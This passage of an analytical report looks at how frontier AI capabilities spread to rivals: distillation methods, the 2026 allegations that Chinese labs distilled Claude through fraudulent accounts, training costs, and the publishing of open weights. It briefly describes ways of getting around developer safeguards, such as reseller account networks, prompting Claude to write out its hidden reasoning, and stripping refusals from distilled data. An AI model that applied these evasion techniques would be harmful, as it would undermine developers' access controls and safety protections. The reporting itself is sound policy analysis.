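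*q*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

The number *T*, called the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose the teacher is given a photograph of a BMW and assigns a score of 10 to "BMW", 5 to "garbage truck" and 0 to "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can learn from them that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

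Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

*L* = −λ*T*<sup>2</sup> Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log *q*<sub>i</sub> − (1 − λ) log *q̂*<sub>c</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the same high temperature, and *q̂*<sub>c</sub> is the student's probability for the correct label at a temperature of 1. The first term is smallest when the student matches the teacher, and the second is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the correct label. λ sets the balance between them, and Hinton and his co-authors generally got the best results by giving most of the weight to the first term. The factor *T*<sup>2</sup> keeps that term from losing influence as the temperature rises.

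On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors. The smaller student network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the teacher. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they adjusted a single setting to make the student more likely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

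### Distillation through an API

Customers of a closed language model usually see only the words it writes, without the probabilities of all the words it could have written. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert points out that this rules out the original method. What people now call distillation is a simpler process:

1. Collect prompts that cover the skills the student should learn.
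2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, with its reasoning if possible.
3. Throw out bad examples, for instance by running the code or checking the solutions to maths problems.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict the text that remains.

For a prompt *x* and a saved answer made up of the word fragments *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the student minimises

*L* = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>).

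Training a student model on a closed model's text uses the same next-word prediction as pre-training, except that another model wrote the text. The text shows which words the teacher produced but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives, so the student learns less from each example than in the original distillation method.

Distillation can use a small dataset. In a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 10,750 examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. They built the dataset by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Developers can also have the teacher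 model grade the student model's outputs during reinforcement learning, which LawAI counts as distillation in the modern sense.

### From copying style to copying reasoning

Stanford's Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA in March 2023, made distillation look cheap. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 examples written by people, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more for under $500, and then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them in three hours for under $100. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

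Meta had already paid for the expensive part, training LLaMA. The comparison also used mostly everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, on which a stronger model can do little better than a weaker one. Alpaca often made things up, and for example wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned student models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But broad imitation did not improve the students' factual knowledge, coding or problem solving. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students did pick up ChatGPT's style, and the share of their answers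 with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, its score rose to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge a model already has from pre-training, so a better base model helps more than extra imitation data. They tested only small models and simple methods, and acknowledged that using the teacher model in reinforcement learning might give better results.

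In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that reasoning can transfer as well. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and a set format, without human examples of reasoning. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. After further training produced R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked out step by step. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning instead.

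This probably worked so much better than the imitation of 2023 because the examples included the full reasoning, the developers could check many of the answers, and the student models were stronger to begin with. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see everything that model wrote. Developers of closed models now usually hide the full reasoning, and Lambert thinks Google probably began hiding Gemini's because it feared distillation.

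### The accusations of 2026

Around the time R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning, as Lambert recalls in Interconnects. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

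| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which yields reasoning examples even when the original reasoning is hidden. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check the logs behind these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it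 accused.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' central claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that Moonshot took data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

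The agencies described the methods in detail but said less about their effects. They linked DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, but many of the teacher models they listed, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out months after R1 and could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence for this.

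The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, according to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

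Distillation is also common outside China. Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to get this data. The complaint against the Chinese companies is strongest on false accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning.

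### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert has argued the second view in most detail, beginning with the size of the campaigns. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. If Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments), together they totaled 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens, and he thinks one ten times as large would be reasonable. He therefore accepts that the campaigns could have meaningfully improved the companies' post-training, but doubts that they were crucial.

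His doubt rests mainly on the growing share of reinforcement learning in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a developer cannot substitute Claude's, and producing them takes most of the computing power. Examples from a stronger model are useful earlier, when the model is first learning a new field. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, calls this the start of a long process and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes distillation as a very good way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

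Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, fits this account. Z.ai kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to more post-training, with more computing power and a wider range of tasks. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert argues that a company cannot distil the environments a model practises in or the systems that run them. He gives more weight to the speed of release, since Z.ai probably publishes within days of finishing a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Chinese companies may also be buying some of the same practice tasks as their American rivals. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* cites Moonshot's estimate that changes to design, data and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2.

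Lambert thinks Fable 5 arrived too late for its outputs to have had any effect on Kimi K3, but the agencies allege that Moonshot used those outputs to train the model. Both could be nearly right if Moonshot collected the outputs but gained little from them.

Lambert builds open models and opposes broad restrictions on them, and he has not seen the Chinese companies' training records. But his account of how the training works is more informative than a count of exchanges, which shows how hard a company tried to distil but very little about what it gained. The public evidence supports the claim that distillation saves Chinese developers time and computing power in post-training, but not that it is the main reason they have caught up. Better evidence would come from comparing versions of a model trained with and without the distilled data, or from seeing whether a company slows down after losing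 access to the closed model.

### Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits

In a joint British and American government test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. This gap is much larger than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude would be trained on plenty of ordinary programming but very few exploits.

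The 2023 imitation study makes this plausible, since its student models improved only on tasks that their training data covered well. If it is right, a closed developer's safeguards also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills to its imitators, though the developer cannot stop them from learning general skills.

The test cannot confirm this. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers probably could not have obtained the same answers, whether or not Moonshot had distilled Claude. A company that built its model entirely by itself and focused on everyday programming would get the same pattern of scores.

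Lambert describes US laboratories as far ahead on CritPt, a benchmark of difficult physics problems, even though closed developers have much less reason to block theoretical physics than hacking. Apparently, Chinese models can trail badly in a hard new field without a filter causing the gap. A stronger test would compare many fields of similar difficulty and check whether the gap is consistently wider where closed models refuse to answer.

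Even if the filters explain Kimi K3's score, a developer can make up the loss through its own training. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as its predecessor but had more post-training, was substantially better at finding flaws and analysing exploits. Distillation is a reasonable guess about Kimi K3, but there is too little evidence to treat it as the explanation.

### Withholding the service

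The models in these campaigns were all closed. Withholding weights does not stop distillation, because a student model can be trained on the teacher's answers alone. But it makes distillation harder, since a closed developer can hide the model's output probabilities and reasoning, ban accounts and look for suspicious patterns.

A developer has to withhold the service to stop distillation. Rivals cannot collect answers from a model that only the developer's staff can use, and they get far fewer from a restricted release such as Claude Mythos Preview's, unless someone in the selected group helps them or they break in. In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, predicts that stopping distillation would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies, because large ones such as ByteDance have plenty of data of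 their own.

Withholding the service also affects far more people than withholding the weights, including every business that would have paid for access. A developer could compromise by offering a model only in its own apps, which are harder to query in bulk, but Lambert doubts that any leading company will give up its API soon. As another compromise, the three US agencies recommended secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that this would also affect some ordinary customers, who would have no way of knowing. Premise 5 of the futility argument, about the burden on legitimate users, therefore applies more strongly to measures against distillation than to withholding weights alone.

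A developer that keeps a model private for longer delays every rival that is waiting to train on its answers. If the developer opens its service *r* months after finishing the model, and a rival then needs *d* months to collect answers, train a student and publish it, distillation makes the capability public *r* + *d* months after the original model was finished. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that collection can begin almost immediately, so most of *d* is probably spent on training and testing.

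Such a student will usually stay behind, because distillation cannot start until the teacher is available, and by then the teacher's developer is working on the next model. Gudibande and colleagues add that a student trained purely by imitation can at best roughly match its teacher. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. Xu has suggested that American companies might benefit from allowing some distillation, since rivals who depend on it will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead.

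The limit no longer applies once a student model learns from more than imitation. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A Chinese company could likewise start by training on Claude's answers and then improve on them through reinforcement learning. Distillation would then help it reach the frontier sooner without holding it to the teacher's level. The argument that distillers always stay behind therefore holds for companies that mainly copy, but Moonshot and Z.ai seem to do much more.

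Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that some safety behavior did carry over, as their student models became less toxic when they imitated more of ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals. But a distiller can delete every refusal before training.

Smaller groups can distil too, provided they want a narrow skill and have an open-weight model to start from. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train specialised systems. A criminal group could use the same method for a few hundred dollars, as Alpaca's developers did. But to train a model to write exploits, the group would first have to get thousands of good examples from the teacher model despite its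 safeguards, and it may be easier to wait for an open-weight model that already has the skill.

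## What it costs to rebuild a frontier model: compute, data and talent

A rival that cannot copy a closed model's weights has to train its own model. Distillation makes this easier, but the rival still needs many chips, unpublished training data, and staff who have done similar work before. A small group cannot meet these requirements today, but a large company can within months. The requirements also fall every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, or compute.

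### The cost of a training run

Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert them into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in a real run. Nvidia's H800, a chip for the Chinese market, has a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation in pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

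Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that pre-training Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. On H800s at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that would take 27 million chip-hours and cost $54 million. Other values within Denain and Wu's ranges give costs from about $30 million to $135 million.

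The cost of the most expensive training runs has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI estimates up to July 2026 that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. These estimates cover energy and wear on the hardware but leave out salaries. In a 2024 study that included research staff, Epoch AI found that staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model and hardware 47–67%. In the same study, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

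Developers spend most of their research budgets on things other than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of this paid for the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Over roughly the following year, final runs accounted for 12% of Z.ai's $216 million and 23% of MiniMax's $141 million. Spending at the frontier has since grown greatly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though this includes the cost of serving customers.

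### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 became famous as the price of a near-frontier model. The company calculated it by multiplying 2.8 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries, and the US agencies would add the cost of distilled data.

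If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, V3's research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. This estimate is rough, because the three companies' shares cover a year of work on several models. But even $58 million is about a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so V3 is still good evidence that a follower can work cheaply.

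The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate only of what a company would pay to repeat the run if it already had DeepSeek's recipe, data and engineers. A follower is somewhere between that position and starting from nothing. Denain and Wu point out that it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but much of the difference comes from its Hailuo video models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

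### Where the chips are

Even a rich company may be unable to buy the chips it wants. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

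China makes its own chips, but not nearly enough. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

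Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese customers can also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI.

Whether Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips directly depends on both the US and Chinese governments. In the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese customers could use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, while the Chinese government was telling its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations warned against loosening the US controls, calculating that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories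 could supply until at least 2028.

The controls have kept China short of compute but have not stopped its largest companies from training big models. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would take about 49 days to complete a pre-training run the size of Kimi K3's, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s would take about five. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat performs below the leading models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important runs. A company can tolerate an extra six weeks on the final run, but slower chips probably hurt more during the months of experiments before it, when researchers must wait for one result before choosing what to try next.

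### Data that rivals cannot download

Much of the text for pre-training comes from the public web, so any well-funded developer can collect it. Post-training data is harder to get.

Some of it is human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. In the usual method, the reward model gives the answers scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

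1 / (1 + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)).

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score highly. Choosing between two emails takes no special training, but only a doctor can usefully compare two medical diagnoses, so good feedback is expensive. But how to get it is not much of a secret, and a rival with enough money can hire doctors too.

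Reinforcement learning also needs environments in which a model can practise. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a real program with a bug, tools to edit and run the code, and tests that check whether the fix works. In a blog post quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai described making its environments for GLM-5.3 "more like real units of expert work". Building such environments takes engineers and specialists a long time, but a company that cannot build enough can buy them. Interconnects reports that American data companies are among the sellers to Chinese developers.

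Proprietary usage data is the hardest to buy. A company with millions of customers can see what they ask for, where its agents get stuck, and which suggestions customers reject. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more of this data than a newcomer does, but Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, judged that compute, purchased data and user data together had given the leading American companies only "relatively fine margins". He added that popular benchmarks probably miss some of their lead.

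A follower can also get by with less data by building a model that does fewer things. GLM-5.3 handles only text, and Lambert thinks it is probably narrower than the best American models, whose developers have to serve customers with many different uses. He expects open models to stay closest to the frontier in programming, where developers can train on public code and check answers automatically. That matters for misuse because hacking requires many of the same skills.

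### Know-how and the people who have it

The other barrier is tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. In a training run on tens of thousands of chips, one slow machine can hold up all the others, and small arithmetic errors can ruin weeks of work. Engineers have to notice these problems early and know whether to continue or return to a saved copy. Meituan says it finished training LongCat without ever returning to a saved copy, partly because it had built systems to catch random memory errors. A new team with the same chips but only textbook knowledge would probably do much worse.

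AI developers used to publish more of this knowledge. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed that efficiency improvements had come to spread mainly through employees who changed companies. Lambert also describes Silicon Valley researchers who discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends, and Chinese developers who build openly on one another's ideas.

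Talent gives followers no general advantage, because they can lose researchers to the leading companies as well as hire from them. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Still, a company such as Z.ai, which has close ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing, has plenty of able people to recruit.

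Sometimes a rival only needs to know that a capability is possible in order to rebuild it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely guesswork.

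### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues set out a simple model of how falling costs spread capabilities. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buys a compute budget *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*). Its algorithms turn that budget into performance *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*). Together,

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)).

Hardware and algorithms improve each year, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which benefits the leaders as well as everyone else.

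Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy. It fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of nearly four a year. The price performance of AI chips had been improving by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and better algorithms accounted for most of the rest of the fall. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, before any gain from hardware.

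Suppose, a little cautiously, that a capability costs $100 million today and gets three times cheaper each year. After *t* years it costs 100/3<sup>*t*</sup> million dollars. A group with $5 million can afford it when 3<sup>*t*</sup> = 20, so

*t* = ln 20 / ln 3 ≈ 2.7 years.

The wait depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget | Wait for a capability that costs $100 million today |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.6 years |
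| $10 million | 2.1 years |
| $5 million | 2.7 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years |
| $5,000 | 9.0 years |

The leader also gets three times as much from each dollar, so by the time the group with $5 million reaches today's frontier, the leader will have moved past it. If the leader also doubles its spending every year, which is roughly what Poleg's chart shows since 2023, the group falls further behind. The leader's new capability next year will cost $200 million, and the group will need ln 40 / ln 3, or 3.4 years, to reach it.

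The performance effect helps a company or country that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. It does much less to prevent misuse, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears. The access effect determines when that danger arrives, unless defenders can use the better model to protect themselves.

These sums assume that everyone benefits equally from the improvements. But leading developers keep many of their methods secret, and Epoch AI notes that some of the most important advances save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Costs may therefore fall more slowly for a small group than the table shows.

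### Why the lag is months and not years

Open models lag closed ones by only months because large companies are doing the catching up. If small groups had to do it, the lag would be several years. Moonshot, one of these large companies, raised $3.5 billion in its 2026 funding round, according to Cunningham. In the example above, a company that can spend $50 million on a final training run waits about seven months.

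Budgets do not fully explain how far companies lag behind the leader. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the simple model, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind. But the gap in training compute is narrower than the gap in total compute, because a company with more customers uses more of its compute to serve them. Followers also save money by copying ideas that the leaders have already tested and by distilling the leaders' models. Chinese companies also tend to release models much sooner after finishing them, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are.

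*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out how it did so and close the gap. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation can fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept working. The gap might also widen as American companies open much larger data centres and use their best models to speed up their own research.

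### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

Replicating a withheld model depends heavily on the follower's resources, but an early example, GPT-2, required only modest ones. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their model showed that OpenAI could not hold the capability back by withholding its weights, which it published in November.

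GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Training it would have cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute, more than the two graduates who had replicated GPT-2 could afford. The South Korean company Naver announced a Korean-language model of similar size a year later, but the public had to wait longer for the weights of such a model. Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B on request in May 2022, and in July a large international collaboration released BLOOM, which it had trained on a French public supercomputer.

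In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that access to compute had been the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, followed by the need for skilled engineers. By then, falling costs were already letting more developers reach GPT-3's performance. Pilz and colleagues note that the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match it for about a tenth of the original price.

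The Tsinghua laboratory behind the GLM series published a model on this scale, GLM-130B, in 2022. Z.ai, the company that grew out of the laboratory, has since shown that a developer does not always need a new pre-training run to catch up. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, and said all of GLM-5.3's improvements came from post-training. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on the company's own programming test and more than twice as high on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws. Z.ai said the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected, and initially withheld the weights for security testing.

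Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights, so a competitor with enough environments, compute and skilled staff could have skipped pre-training too. Estimates of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch don't account for this shortcut.

### Who still cannot do it

These barriers still stop individuals, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, and most universities and start-ups from building a frontier model from scratch. Most governments cannot build one either unless they buy or borrow a great many chips. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, a group with $100,000 will need to wait more than six years to afford a capability that costs $100 million today.

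The barriers do not stop companies with hundreds of millions of dollars, an experienced team and a steady supply of chips, and the number of such companies will grow. Epoch AI found that the first notable model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations appeared in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Since Kimi K3 apparently needed only a quarter of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the number of companies able to come close to the frontier may grow even faster.

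Premise 1 of the futility argument, that a capability will eventually reach everyone, is therefore well supported for large developers. For everyone else, rebuilding is usually too slow to explain a lag of only months. A small group gets a recent capability that quickly only if a large developer publishes a model that has it.

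## Companies that choose to publish their weights

Very few developers publish weights that come close to the frontier. When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, it compared the model with seven other open-weight models on twelve benchmarks. On each benchmark, either Ergo or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of the eight. The table shows what the highest open-weight score would have been on four of these benchmarks if Moonshot alone, or both Moonshot and Amazon, had kept their weights private.

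| Benchmark | Best open score | Without Moonshot | Without Moonshot and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 89.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming agents) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific tasks) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |

Other publishers would fill the gap almost completely in professional work but would fall far short in scientific tasks. Amazon ran many of these tests itself and left out DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models might have made the difference smaller.

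### The publishers

Chinese companies have had the most capable open-weight models for most of the time since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have also published leading models, and several other Chinese companies have many users. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* listed the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. All five were open-weight models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. In Europe, Mistral has released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters.

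The American companies that publish weights include Nvidia (Nemotron), Thinking Machines (Inkling), Amazon and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Google, which do so for their less capable models. Meta has published the weights of two language models in its Muse series, Muse Spark Open and Glimmer. Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, which Meta released in August under the Apache 2.0 licence. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) presents the release as a change of direction, but Meta still keeps Muse Wonder closed. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology.

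### Why they publish

Moonshot does not have enough chips to serve everyone who wants its models. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, but it still planned to publish the weights a week later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that by publishing weights "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and API access, and because its licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, it can also ask them for a share of their income. Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so hosts can use Chinese chips too.

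Publishing also lets a follower undercut the leaders. When many companies host the same model, they have to compete on price. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. That price gap is a serious problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to recover much larger research budgets. A follower risks less by publishing, because few customers would pay a high price for a closed model that is the fourth or fifth best.

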